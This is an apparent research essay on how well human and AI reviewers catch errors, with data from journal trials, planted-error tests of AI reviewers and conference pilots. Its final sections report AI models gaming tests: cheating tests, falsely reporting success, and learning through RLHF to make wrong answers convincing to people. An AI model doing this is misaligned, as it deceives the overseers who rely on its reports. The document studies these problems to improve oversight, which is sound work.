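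*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016), the main summary of this research, has the same problem. It combined the training trials and found no improvement in the quality of reviews. But it used the *BMJ* trial's scores for the third paper, so its result provides little evidence about the first few months after training.

Houry and colleagues suspect that journals give feedback too long after the reviewer has finished thinking about the paper, with no quick chance to try again. An organisation that plants errors in AI output could tell reviewers what they missed as soon as they submit their report. Nobody has shown that this works, but it would correct the fault that Houry and colleagues describe. Trainees' opinions of the training cannot replace measurements of its effect. At the *BMJ*, about four-fifths of both trained groups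 expected their reviews to improve.

Training is also more worthwhile for full-time checkers than for volunteers who review a few papers a year. Suppose a checker who reads eight reports a day spends one day at a workshop that raises detection from 24% to 33%, as at the *BMJ*. If every report contains one error, the checker detects about 1.9 fewer errors that day and an average of 0.09 more in each later report. That makes up the loss after about 21 reports, or less than three days. Even if the benefit disappeared by six months, a short refresher every three months or so would be worth the time. Self-study would take even less time, and did at least as well.

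### Specialists and checklists

An organisation can add a reviewer with expertise the others lack instead of trying to improve the reviewers it has. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, tested this at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal, by randomly dividing manuscripts into four groups. Every manuscript went to two clinical reviewers. In one group those reviewers also received a suggested reporting checklist, in another a statistician also reviewed the manuscript, in a third the journal did both, and in the fourth it did neither. Two assessors who did not know which group each manuscript was in scored 115 manuscripts before and after revision, rating 36 features from 1 to 5.

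Adding a statistician to ordinary review raised a manuscript's total score by 5.5 points more than ordinary review alone (95% interval 4.3 to 6.7). Manuscripts improved by about ten points with a statistician and by under five without one. The ten-point gain raised the average rating per feature from roughly 2.3 to 2.6 out of five. The checklist added 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant, and nobody recorded whether reviewers had opened it.

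The statistician was also a third reviewer, so some of the gain may have come from simply adding a reviewer. A fairer test would have given the control group a third clinician. Expertise probably still explains much of the gain, since the description of statistical methods improved most. Bruce and colleagues combined this trial with an earlier one by the same team at the same journal. They estimated that adding a statistician improved manuscript quality by 0.58 standard deviations, but the interval ran from 0.19 to 0.98 and the estimate was based on only 105 manuscripts.

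A later trial at *Medicina Clínica*, *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* by Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, combined the two ideas. A senior statistician checked some of the manuscripts against a published reporting guideline and asked the authors for whatever was missing. Of the manuscripts that got this extra review, 43% improved in overall quality, compared with 20% of the others. The average gain was 0.25 points on a five-point scale, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.54, so the evidence is suggestive but not firm. The statistician took about 70 minutes to read each manuscript and write the review.

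Authors followed the guideline-based requests less closely than those from ordinary reviewers. Cobo and colleagues think this is because high standards are hard to meet once a study is over. If the researchers never worked out how many patients they needed, they can't honestly add the calculation afterwards. An AI system asked for a missing justification, however, might readily write one that played no part in the original work. The reviewer should therefore ask for a record that the step took place, and treat a new paragraph without such a record as a warning sign.

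Sending reviewers a checklist seems to achieve very little. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two trials at journals including the *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*. For a random half of manuscripts, the journal emailed each reviewer the ten most important and most often neglected reporting items and asked them to check each one. Among 243 published trial reports, authors had adequately covered 69.3% of the items with the reminder and 66.6% without it. Among 178 published trial plans, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than about eight percentage points in the first trial and six in the second.

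### One narrow job

A checklist can do much more when completing it is the reviewer's only job. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial. After an online training module, each assessed one manuscript with a tool that broke eight reporting requirements into small yes-or-no questions. They also used the tool to compare the trial's main outcome with the one registered in advance. The instructions allowed 30 minutes. Chauvin's team compared the junior researchers' answers with earlier reports by the journals' own reviewers, which averaged 2.5 per manuscript. Pairs of experienced researchers supplied the correct answers.

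The juniors detected 86% of the incompletely reported items, while the journals' reviewers together mentioned 20%. For main outcomes that had changed since registration, the figures were 61% and 11%. The juniors also wrongly flagged more of the adequately reported items, 39% compared with the reviewers' 23%. Across all nine checks, the junior raised three correct flags and two false ones on a typical manuscript, while the journal's reviewers raised 0.7 correct and 1.1 false.

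The journals' reviewers criticised complete items about as often as incomplete ones, so their comments barely helped an editor tell the two apart. The juniors classified 6.4 of the nine checks correctly per manuscript and the journals' reviewers 5.0, but someone who flagged nothing would have scored 5.5. Some of the reviewers' false alarms may have been reasonable requests, since an item counted as incomplete only if the gap would seriously hinder someone combining the results of several trials.

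The results also varied widely from one question to another:

| What the juniors checked | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 89% | 5% |
| How the researchers generated the random sequence | 76% | 15% |
| How they hid the next assignment from recruiters | 82% | 28% |
| How many patients took part at each stage | 92% | 79% |
| Harms to patients | 97% | 92% |

It is easier to check whether a paper gives a registration number than to judge whether it describes harms fully enough. On harms, the juniors flagged 97% of the inadequate papers but also 92% of the adequate ones, so their flags did little to distinguish between them.

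This was not a randomised comparison. The juniors differed from the journals' reviewers in their training, tool and instructions, and the study cannot separate the effects of these differences. It doesn't show that novices review better than experts, who might have done even better with the same tool. The most likely reason for the gap is that the juniors had to answer every question, whereas the journals' reviewers could skip questions. That would also help to explain why the emailed reminders failed, since they added ten items to reviewers' existing work without requiring an answer to any. Speich and colleagues also measured the published article, so a reviewer might have spotted an omission that the author then left uncorrected.

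An organisation that checks AI output can give less experienced people the mechanical checks, such as whether a cited paper exists or whether a number in the text matches the table. Each person would take one narrow set of questions and have to answer all of them. The organisation should first try each question on outputs for which it knows the answer, then rewrite or drop any that produce results like those for the question about harms. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that journals use a similar first stage, which would leave experts free for the rest, but they say the two-stage process still needs to be tested in a trial.

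### Discussion

When reviewers disagree, discussion could help if one of them explains an error that the others overlooked, but it could also make them agree without making them more accurate. The latter seems to have happened in Carnes and Pier's mock NIH panels, where discussion raised agreement within panels but not between them. If discussion had made each panel more accurate, the panels should also have moved closer to each other.

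Boudreau describes a larger test at the Academy of Finland, a research funder. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) matched 30 reviewers by expertise and randomly divided them into two panels, which assessed the same 65 proposals. Two members of each panel first scored a proposal separately from 1 to 6, and the panel then discussed it and agreed on a score. The two panels' agreed scores differed by two points or more for 26% of proposals. If each panel had averaged its two initial scores instead, the gap would have been that large for only 14%.

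Part of this advantage arises because averages cluster near the middle of the scale, so they are less often far apart. But kappa between the panels was 0.23 with either method, so there is no sign that the meetings were worth holding. With only 65 proposals, the intervals are wide, and the meetings could still have had a modest benefit or done modest harm.

A simple example shows how agreement can rise without any gain in accuracy. Three reviewers give a report 3, 6 and 9, an average of 6. If each moves halfway towards the average, the scores become 4.5, 6 and 7.5. The disagreement has halved, but the average is still 6, so the organisation knows no more than before. If the second and third instead move halfway towards the first, the scores become 3, 4.5 and 6, and the average drops to 4.5. The first reviewer's opinion now makes up two-thirds of the average and each of the others a sixth.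 If the original errors were independent with variance *v*, the error variance of the new average is:

v × [(2/3)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)²] = v / 2

Without the discussion, it would have been v / 3. The three reviewers are now worth only two.

Reviewers change their scores when they learn what others think. Boudreau recounts an experiment by Lane and colleagues (2022) in two grant competitions at Harvard Medical School. After reviewers had scored a proposal, the researchers showed most of them an invented range of scores, supposedly from other reviewers, and let them revise their own. Reviewers lowered their scores by an average of 0.75 points after seeing a lower range and raised them by an average of 0.43 after seeing a higher one. None of the few reviewers who were shown only their own score changed it.

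Boudreau calls the convergence nearly universal, because only two of 761 responses moved away from the invented scores. But if reviewers could change their scores only by whole points, an average rise of 0.43 means that more than half of those who saw a higher range did not change their scores. The effect is still worrying, because the invented scores contained no information about the proposals. Lane and colleagues argue that criticism sways reviewers more than praise does. But among reviewers who started near the middle of the scale, and so had room to move either way, the two effects were almost equal, at 0.62 down and 0.56 up.

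Reviewers who saw lower scores also wrote longer comments and listed more weaknesses. They may have looked again and found real problems, or been justifying a score they had already decided to lower. The experiment couldn't show which, because it had no list of real problems to compare the reviews against.

Who speaks first seems to matter less. Stelmakh and colleagues tested this in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, which covered 1,544 papers and 2,797 reviewers at a leading machine-learning conference. For some papers, the most favourable reviewer was asked to open the discussion, and for others the least favourable. They found no evidence that this changed which papers the conference accepted. The reviewers had all written their own reviews beforehand, which may have made them less likely to follow the first speaker. The result is compatible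 with the Harvard one, because people can move towards what they think is the group's opinion without giving the first speaker extra weight.

Bruce and colleagues provide some evidence that reviewers also behave differently when they are named. Across several trials, reviewers who knew that the authors or other reviewers would learn their names wrote slightly better reviews, by 0.14 standard deviations. Their odds of recommending rejection were also only 0.56 times as high, although this varied a lot between trials. If half of anonymous reviewers would reject a paper, about 36% of named ones would. Someone checking an AI-written report for colleagues might also be less willing to reject it if named, so the organisation may want to keep the reviewer's name from the team that submitted it.

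Each reviewer of AI output should submit a list of defects before seeing anyone else's, and the organisation should keep the original lists. The reviewers can then decide through discussion which reported defects are real, but nobody should withdraw one merely because the others missed it. Withdrawing such defects would have lost most of the discrepancies that the three Imperial College scientists found.

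### Why behaviour changes more easily than judgement

Reforms other than payments and deadlines also fit Boudreau's pattern of changing what reviewers do more easily than how they assess the work. At *Annals of Neurology*, for example, Johnston and colleagues (2007) let editors reject unpromising manuscripts without sending them out for review. The average time to a decision fell from 48 days to 18, and the number of reviewers per submission fell from 2.3 to 0.7. Reviewers rated the accepted papers about as highly as before.

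| Intervention | Kind of outcome | What changed | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop or self-study (Schroter and colleagues) | Errors found | 0.8 to 1.0 more of nine | After 2–3 months; smaller and not significant at about six |
| Written feedback (Callaham and colleagues) | Review quality | No detectable gain | Over about two years |
| Mentoring (Houry and colleagues) | Review quality | 0.1 points of five, not significant | Over four years |
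| Added statistician (Cobo and colleagues, first trial) | Report quality | 5.5 points on a scale from 36 to 180 | After revision |
| Suggested checklist (same trial) | Report quality | 0.9 points, not significant | After revision |
| Statistician using a guideline (Cobo and colleagues, second trial) | Report quality | 0.25 points of five, not significant | After revision |
| Emailed reminder (Speich and colleagues) | Report completeness | 2.7 and 0.5 percentage points, not significant | At publication |
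| Narrow tool for juniors (Chauvin and colleagues) | Omissions found | 86% against 20%, with more false alarms | On one manuscript each |
| Panel discussion (Fogelholm and colleagues) | Agreement between panels | None: kappa 0.23 either way | Straight after discussion |
| Invented scores (Lane and colleagues) | Agreement with the invented scores | Down 0.75 or up 0.43 points | Immediately |
| Early screening by editors (Johnston and colleagues) | Speed | 30 days faster | At the decision |

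Boudreau's explanation is that reviewers mostly have to judge how important or plausible new work is before anyone can know. Workshops and reminders don't supply the missing knowledge, so they can't improve the judgement much. This explains well why reviewers struggle to rank strong proposals, but less well why they overlook faulty randomisation, which a trained reader can identify from the methods section.

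Boudreau accepts that such basic flaws are different, because reviewers can recognise them from established, widely shared rules. Journals currently rely on each reviewer to remember those rules while also thinking about everything else. On this view, the narrow tool worked because it directed people's attention to the right places, and it did not have to improve their judgement. A second way round the limit is to add a specialist, as when the statistician brought knowledge that the clinicians lacked.

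The invented scores show that judgements can change a lot for bad reasons, so the hard part is making them more accurate. The *BMJ* training may have done this. It changed verdicts in the right direction, and the change lasted six months in the self-study group, but those reviewers may only have become stricter.

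## Adding AI reviewers

Organisations divide the work largely because reviewers don't have time to read everything. An AI reviewer can read every output in full, often for less than a dollar, so it could relieve much of that shortage. Its value depends on how many errors it catches that existing reviewers would miss, and on how long people spend dismissing its false alarms.

### How many planted errors AI reviewers catch

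In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used AI models to insert errors into published machine-learning papers. Each error was meant to invalidate one of the paper's main claims. They then asked five leading models to identify the faulty passage. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5, included the right passage in its first three guesses for 19% of the errors and in its first ten for 39%.

Between March and June 2026, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* tested 11 AI systems on 100 errors planted in psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71, and the weakest system, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. The errors were different from those in *FLAWS*, so better models may explain only part of the rise from 39% to 71%.

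*Auditing AI peer reviewers* reports similar rates for 357 errors planted in 30 new papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The researchers had built one of the 12 systems themselves, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies with software that repeats calculations and fetches cited papers. It caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. GPT-5.5, with long instructions but no tools, caught 61% and 81%.

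*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer built for AAAI, a large AI conference. The reviewer checks for a different kind of weakness at each stage. It caught 64% of 783 planted errors, compared with 43% for the same kind of model given one general prompt.

| Test | Planted errors | Best detection rate | False alarms measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
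| Xi and colleagues | 713 | 39%, with ten guesses | No |
| Biswas and colleagues | 783 | 64% | No |
| *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* | 100 | 71% | No |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, astrophysics | 177 | 71% | Yes |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, machine learning | 180 | 81% | Yes |

The highest of these rates are more than twice the 29% from the *BMJ* trial, but the papers and errors were different. Only AI systems reviewed the papers in the last two studies, so we don't know how many of those errors people would have caught.

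AI reviewers catch more errors when they are told what to look for. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested three models on astrophysics papers. When simply asked for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught about 60% of the errors, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. A prompt of under 500 words that named four kinds of error raised these rates to 69%, 53% and 21%. The junior researchers in Chauvin's study also did well when they had a definite list of things to check.

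AI reviewers do not always use the tools they are given. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, wrote no checking code when asked only for a referee report, and caught 29% of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote 21 scripts and caught 61%, but it still never opened the cited papers, although it had access to them. Skepthical, which is required to open cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics. No other system caught more than 27%. Skepthical had no such lead in machine learning, perhaps because the other models had learned more of that literature in training.

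Learning to write like a reviewer doesn't seem to be enough to catch errors. The same study included a small model trained on about 79,000 human reviews from machine-learning conferences. It caught fewer than 2% of the errors, even in machine-learning papers.

An AI reviewer can also find an error and then drop it when combining its notes into a final review. In the AAAI system, the stage that assessed a paper's significance caught 53% of the errors planted in that part of the argument, but the final review mentioned only 45% of them. An organisation can avoid losing these findings by keeping the list from each stage, just as it should keep each human reviewer's original list.

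### What the false-alarm figures mean

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten psychology papers and caught 71 planted errors. Nobody checked whether the rest of its comments, more than 40 per paper, were about natural errors, matters of taste or problems that did not exist. A person who took five minutes to assess each of the 512 comments would need more than four hours per paper. Systems that made more comments also tended to catch more planted errors.

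*Auditing AI peer reviewers* is more informative because the systems it tested also reviewed copies without planted errors. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 astrophysics papers, and 3% of them were clearly false. It raised 99 on the machine-learning papers, and 4% of those were clearly false. When GPT-5.5 was given long instructions, 13% of its flags on the machine-learning papers were false.

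These percentages are shares of flags, whereas a false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that are flagged. GPT-5.5's 13% was nine false flags on 15 papers. If each flag was on a different paper and all 15 papers were sound, the false alarm rate would be 60%. The papers probably were not all sound, since the copies still contained any mistakes in the originals. One AI model set aside flags that were open to interpretation, and other models then decided which of the rest were false, so the true number of unhelpful flags is probably higher.

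Flags about mathematics were by far the least reliable. For the stronger systems, 30% of these flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general problems. The short prompt that improved detection also raised the share of false flags in astrophysics, from 1–9% to 17–27%. An organisation that changes its instructions to catch more errors should also test the new instructions on correct outputs.

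### How scientists rated the criticisms

Asking experts is a better way to judge the comments that don't match a planted error. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from three AI reviewers, which could also read the supplementary files and code. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it.

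GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer the scientists considered best on each paper and 36.2% for the one they considered worst. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct less often than the best human's (86% against 92%), but its correct criticisms were more often important.

The best-rated humans still supplied more criticisms that passed all three tests, 544 compared with 259 from GPT-5.2. The researchers limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers wrote about nine on average and could include minor points. Both totals count some criticisms twice, because two scientists rated them, but the best human gave authors about twice as many good criticisms as GPT-5.2 did.

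A higher limit would probably narrow that gap. In a later test by the same team, GPT-5.4 raised 27% of human reviewers' good points with a limit of five and 42% with a limit of 15. An AI judge rated its criticisms as highly at the higher limit as at the lower one.

The ratings are also less certain than they look. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed about its correctness 86% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28 because they rated most criticisms correct.

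The most common complaint in the scientists' written comments was that the AI reviewers lacked knowledge of a field's norms. GPT-5.2, for example, criticised a particle-physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist replied that CERN, the laboratory where the work was done, keeps such details internally and does not expect authors to release them.

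In another 37 comments, scientists complained that an AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, although the paper gave an equation for the correction and explained it over several lines. So AI reviewers can overlook real omissions and also report false ones. A person who is told that information is missing should search the whole output before sending it back to the team that wrote it.

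The AI reviewers were better at tedious work, such as checking statistical assumptions or reading code. One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's equations with its code, and admitted that they don't do this regularly because it takes too long.

### When several models notice the same things

If AI reviewers are cheap, an organisation may want to use many of them. To test how much this would add, Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another. When both reviewers were AIs, 21% of the pairs contained the same criticism of the same part of the paper, compared with 3% when both were human.

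Part of the gap comes from review length, because longer lists produce more pairs that don't match. AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms, so each criticism had about 0.21 × 4.2, or 0.9, matches in another AI's review. Human reviews averaged 8.8, so each criticism had about 0.03 × 8.8, or 0.3, matches in another human's review. By this measure, AI reviewers repeat one another about three times as much as people do, rather than seven times.

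One AI reviewer still adds about as much variety as another person. It raised 27% of the points in a human review, while a second human raised 26%. Liang, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4, a much older model. The second and third AI reviewers add less. Together, the three raised 46% of a human's points, but they would have raised 61% (1 − 0.73³) if each had independently raised 27%.

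The tests with planted errors also show that different systems miss many of the same errors. All 11 systems that reviewed the psychology papers missed the same seven errors out of 100. If they had missed errors independently, and each had found all errors equally hard to catch, the expected number would have been about 0.015. Adding different systems was still worthwhile, since the others caught 22 of the 29 errors that GPT-5.5 missed. Running the same model three times found no new errors.

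Different instructions and tools can matter, as well as different models. Skepthical and Claude Code were among the best systems in astrophysics, but they caught largely different errors. The correlation between their catches was only 0.27, and for errors in citations and numbers it was almost zero, at about 0.04. Skepthical caught 47% of the citation errors and Claude Code caught 27%, so their combined lists would have included about 60%.

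When two models report the same real error, the overlap does little harm because it only wastes the second review. Overlap is more dangerous when the organisation treats agreement as proof. Kohli measured an error correlation of 0.39 among AI judges, and at that level three AI votes are worth only about 1.7 independent ones. A flag from two models therefore still needs checking, and if none of the three flags a problem, that is only weak evidence that the output is sound.

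### Trials at conferences

Conferences have tried AI reviewing on a much larger scale, but their trials mostly measured how reviews changed or what people thought of them, instead of how many errors anyone caught.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested AI feedback on a randomly selected half of the 44,831 reviews for ICLR 2025. An AI system read each selected review and sent the reviewer private suggestions if a comment was vague or rude, or if the paper seemed to answer it already. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative.

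Reviewers who revised their reviews added an average of 80 words, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Comparing everyone selected for feedback with everyone in the control group avoids this problem and gives an average increase of 14 words. Thakkar and colleagues note in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* that this average is lowered by including reviewers who ignored the suggestions.

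The system had instructions not to suggest new criticisms, so the trial provides little evidence about error detection. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, by Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), found from surveys and interviews that reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgement. Reviewers might be equally reluctant to accept an AI's claim that they had missed an error.

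AAAI went further at its 2026 conference, giving all 22,977 papers in full review a clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under a dollar per paper. In a survey with 5,834 responses, 54% of those asked about AI reviews found them useful and 20% did not. Respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones on a five-point scale for finding technical errors, but thought the AI reviews made more technical errors themselves and dwelt more on minor issues.

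Only 14% of the reviewers and more senior committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Perhaps the AI reviews contained little that mattered to the decision, or perhaps people paid little attention to them. We can't tell which from the pilot, because every paper had an AI review and so there was no control group. The people who chose to answer the survey may also have had stronger opinions than the rest. About 47% of the committee members agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have raised.

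ICML had a control group, but it randomised the policy on AI rather than reviewers' actual use of it. Kim, Deng and colleagues took the 16,877 papers at the 2026 conference whose authors allowed reviewers some AI help, and moved a random tenth of them to a policy that banned it. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of six, respectively. Reviews were about 7% longer where reviewers could use AI.

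These results do not show that AI checking makes no difference. The permissive policy let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to look for its weaknesses, so reviewers who followed it would not have used AI checking at all. But in a survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using it in a way the policy did not allow.

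Rule-breaking shrinks the difference between the groups. In a second part of the trial, which randomly assigned policies to reviewers, a detector classified 52% of reviews under the ban as at least partly AI-written, compared with 65% under the permissive policy. If the policy changed how only 13 reviewers in 100 worked, and using AI raised a reviewer's score by half a point, the average scores of the two groups would differ by:

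0.13 × 0.5 ≈ 0.07 points

The 95% interval for the actual difference ran from −0.07 to 0.07, so the trial can't rule out an effect of about that size. The survey suggests a much larger gap in AI use, since 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported some. If that is right, the trial would rule out effects of more than about 0.1 points. Kim, Deng and colleagues reasonably argue that the policy changed reviewers' behaviour, so disobedience can't be the only reason for the tiny effects. But the trial measured scores and decisions, which might not change if an AI helped a reviewer catch several errors in a paper that the conference would have rejected anyway.

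We may learn more from two newer studies, though neither seems to have published results yet. In its 2026 experiment, NeurIPS randomly assigns papers to unassisted review, review with an AI model and little guidance, or review with an AI model and more structured guidance. It also records what reviewers ask the model. However, area chairs will judge the resulting reviews, and they may prefer a polished review that misses an error. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes a study of the usefulness and factual accuracy of AI reviews at a language-processing conference.

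### When people take an AI reviewer's advice

Researchers at AI companies have tested more directly whether AI advice helps people judge AI output. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. People who saw these criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them.

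McAleese and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, did something similar for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their AI critics caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic alone, but caught about the same number of real ones.

The way an AI assistant presents its advice also affects how much reviewers rely on it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports that people checking facts in AI-written answers were more accurate overall with an AI assistant's help. But when the assistant showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, people too often followed it when it was wrong. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only the search results and evidence. This supports hiding a model's stated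 confidence from reviewers until they have reported. The study also found that using the AI's rating when the AI was confident, and a person's rating when it was not, worked better than using either alone.

Without such care, reviewers can end up like Recchia's freelancers, who did about as well as if they had copied every answer from GPT-4. Advice is most likely to help when it gives people something they can check, such as the location of a supposed error. People who are told only that an output is sound have no specific claim to check and less reason to keep looking.

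### Choosing the order, the models and the human checks

Suppose an AI reviewer catches 70% of the errors in a set of reports and a person reading alone catches 29%. If they miss errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.30 × 0.71, or 79%. The order in which they work can decide whether the organisation gets this benefit:

| What the person does | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| Reads the whole report first, then sees the AI's list | 79% |
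| Sees the AI's list first and reads half as effectively | 74% |
| Checks only the passages that the AI flagged | 70% |
| Checks only those passages and wrongly dismisses one real error in ten | 63% |

The numbers are illustrative, and the first two are probably too high because people and AI reviewers are likely to have trouble catching some of the same errors. But a person who checks only what an AI flagged cannot find the errors it missed. For the most important outputs, the person should read the output and submit a list of errors before seeing the AI's list.

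This takes too much work to do for every output, so the AI will often have to review first. Checking its flags also takes time. Skepthical raised about seven flags on each unaltered astrophysics paper, so at ten minutes per flag, a person would need about 70 minutes per paper, which may be longer than reading an output takes. The organisation could ask for only the five most serious problems, though AI reviewers are poor at judging what is serious in a particular field. A better first step is to send the flags to the team that produced the output, so that the team can correct the obvious errors before anyone else reads it. ICML tried this before its 2026 deadline, when an AI tool from Google gave authors private feedback on about 4,500 papers, usually within half an hour.

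Two AI reviewers from different companies are a sensible starting point. They should have different instructions or tools, and at least one should be required to open the sources. Their lists of problems should be merged, and a third model is worth adding only if it catches planted errors that the first two miss. If possible, neither of the first two should belong to the same family as the model that wrote the output. None of these studies tested that precaution, but a model could easily accept an assumption made by a closely related one.

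AI reviewers can do most of the repetitive checks, such as repeating calculations, comparing code with its description and tracing citations. People should decide whether a problem matters, whether a field's normal practice excuses it, and above all whether something is missing. Suppose a fifth of the errors in a set of reports are omissions that the AI reviewer never catches, and it catches 85% of the others, or 68% of all errors. A person who reads everything and finds 29% of the remaining errors raises the total to 77%. If that person instead checks only for missing required items, and finds them at the 86% rate of the junior researchers in Chauvin's study, the total rises to 85%. Those researchers also raised many false alarms, so someone would have to check the reported omissions too.

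## How far the figures carry over to AI output

Most of the detection rates used so far come from people reading scientific papers. Applying them to AI output takes an argument with three premises:

1. A reviewer of a scientific paper misses most of its errors.
2. Checking AI output is a similar task.
3. The organisation can afford only one or two reviewers for each output.

If all three premises are true, divided human checking will miss most of the errors. This conclusion depends on the third premise, because three reviewers would catch 54–64% of the errors at the *BMJ* rate if every flag counted. The first premise is well supported for people who receive a whole manuscript and a general request to review it, but poorly supported for people with a fixed list of questions.

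The second premise is the least certain, and it strongly affects the estimated share of errors caught. If reviewers caught errors in AI output at half the *BMJ* rate of 29%, three reviewers would catch at most 37%. At double the *BMJ* rate, they would catch up to 93%.

### Experts reading AI answers

A few measurements come from AI output itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, collected long solutions to hard problems, most of them written by AI models, and had experts mark what was wrong with them. For comparison with AI reviewers, they also had human experts try to name the error in flawed items:

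| What the experts checked | Flawed items | Named the actual error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions (one clinician) | 160 | 34% | 26–43% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 633 | 60% | 56–63% |
| Arguments with the right verdict on a program but faulty reasons | 314 | 26% | 22–31% |
| Single sentences about law | 196 | 59% | 48–69% |
| Single sentences about Lojban | 98 | 87% | 85–89% |
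| Single sentences about surgery (majority of three clinicians) | 39 | 85% | 74–95% |

The 34% for medical answers is close to the rates in the medical journals' trials, and the models had made these mistakes on their own. But the figure comes from only one clinician, and the questions were chosen to be hard for AI models. An AI model also did the marking, by comparing the clinician's explanation with another expert's, so it could have counted a real problem as a miss if the clinician described it differently.

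Rates were mostly higher when experts had to judge every sentence. That fits the result for Chauvin's junior researchers, who had to answer every question about a manuscript. The subjects and the experts also differed between rows, so the format may explain only part of the gap.

The 26% figure is a bad sign for the checking of reports that reach a correct conclusion through faulty reasoning. Readers seem to check less carefully when the conclusion looks right. The faulty reasoning does harm later, when someone applies it to a case where it gives the wrong answer.

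### Why errors in AI output may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute expect reviewers to do worse on research produced by AI than on research produced by humans. Their main reason is that developers train models on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.

The earlier example with easy errors, which a reviewer catches half the time, and hard ones, which a reviewer catches 7.4% of the time, shows how this would change the figures. Suppose training removes nine-tenths of the easy errors and a tenth of the hard ones:

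| | Easy errors | Hard errors | One reviewer catches | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 29% | 71 |
| After training | 5 | 45 | 12% | 44 |

The detection rate falls by more than half, but fewer errors get through because there are fewer to begin with. A low detection rate on a good model's output therefore doesn't prove that the output has become more dangerous. Because the rate can change this much, an organisation can't reuse one it measured on an older model.

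The problem is worse if training also teaches a model to make wrong answers convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), an early experiment, found that training can do this. When researchers trained models with an imperfect reward, people approved more answers, including more of the wrong ones, although the answers were correct no more often. When the reward was correctness itself, the answers improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On one task, the models trained for correctness explained their answers poorly, and people more often said they were unsure.

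Those models are long out of date, and newer evaluations measure how often models cheat or misreport their work, not how often reviewers are fooled. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports from 2026 on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Models still misreport their work under pressure, then, but Bowkis and colleagues think many such errors are currently easy to catch.

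In one case, an AI-generated mathematical proof fooled its checkers. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review. At least five of the attempts were probably right, but dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts rejected one that the company had been confident about.

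AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes a test of whether another model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. The agent names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model can detect from the name that it is being tested. Few reviewers would think to check a file name. This example is hypothetical, but reviewers did miss the invented citations at NeurIPS. The problem should be worst just after a new model arrives, because once someone has noticed a new type of mistake, the organisation can add it to the list of things to check.

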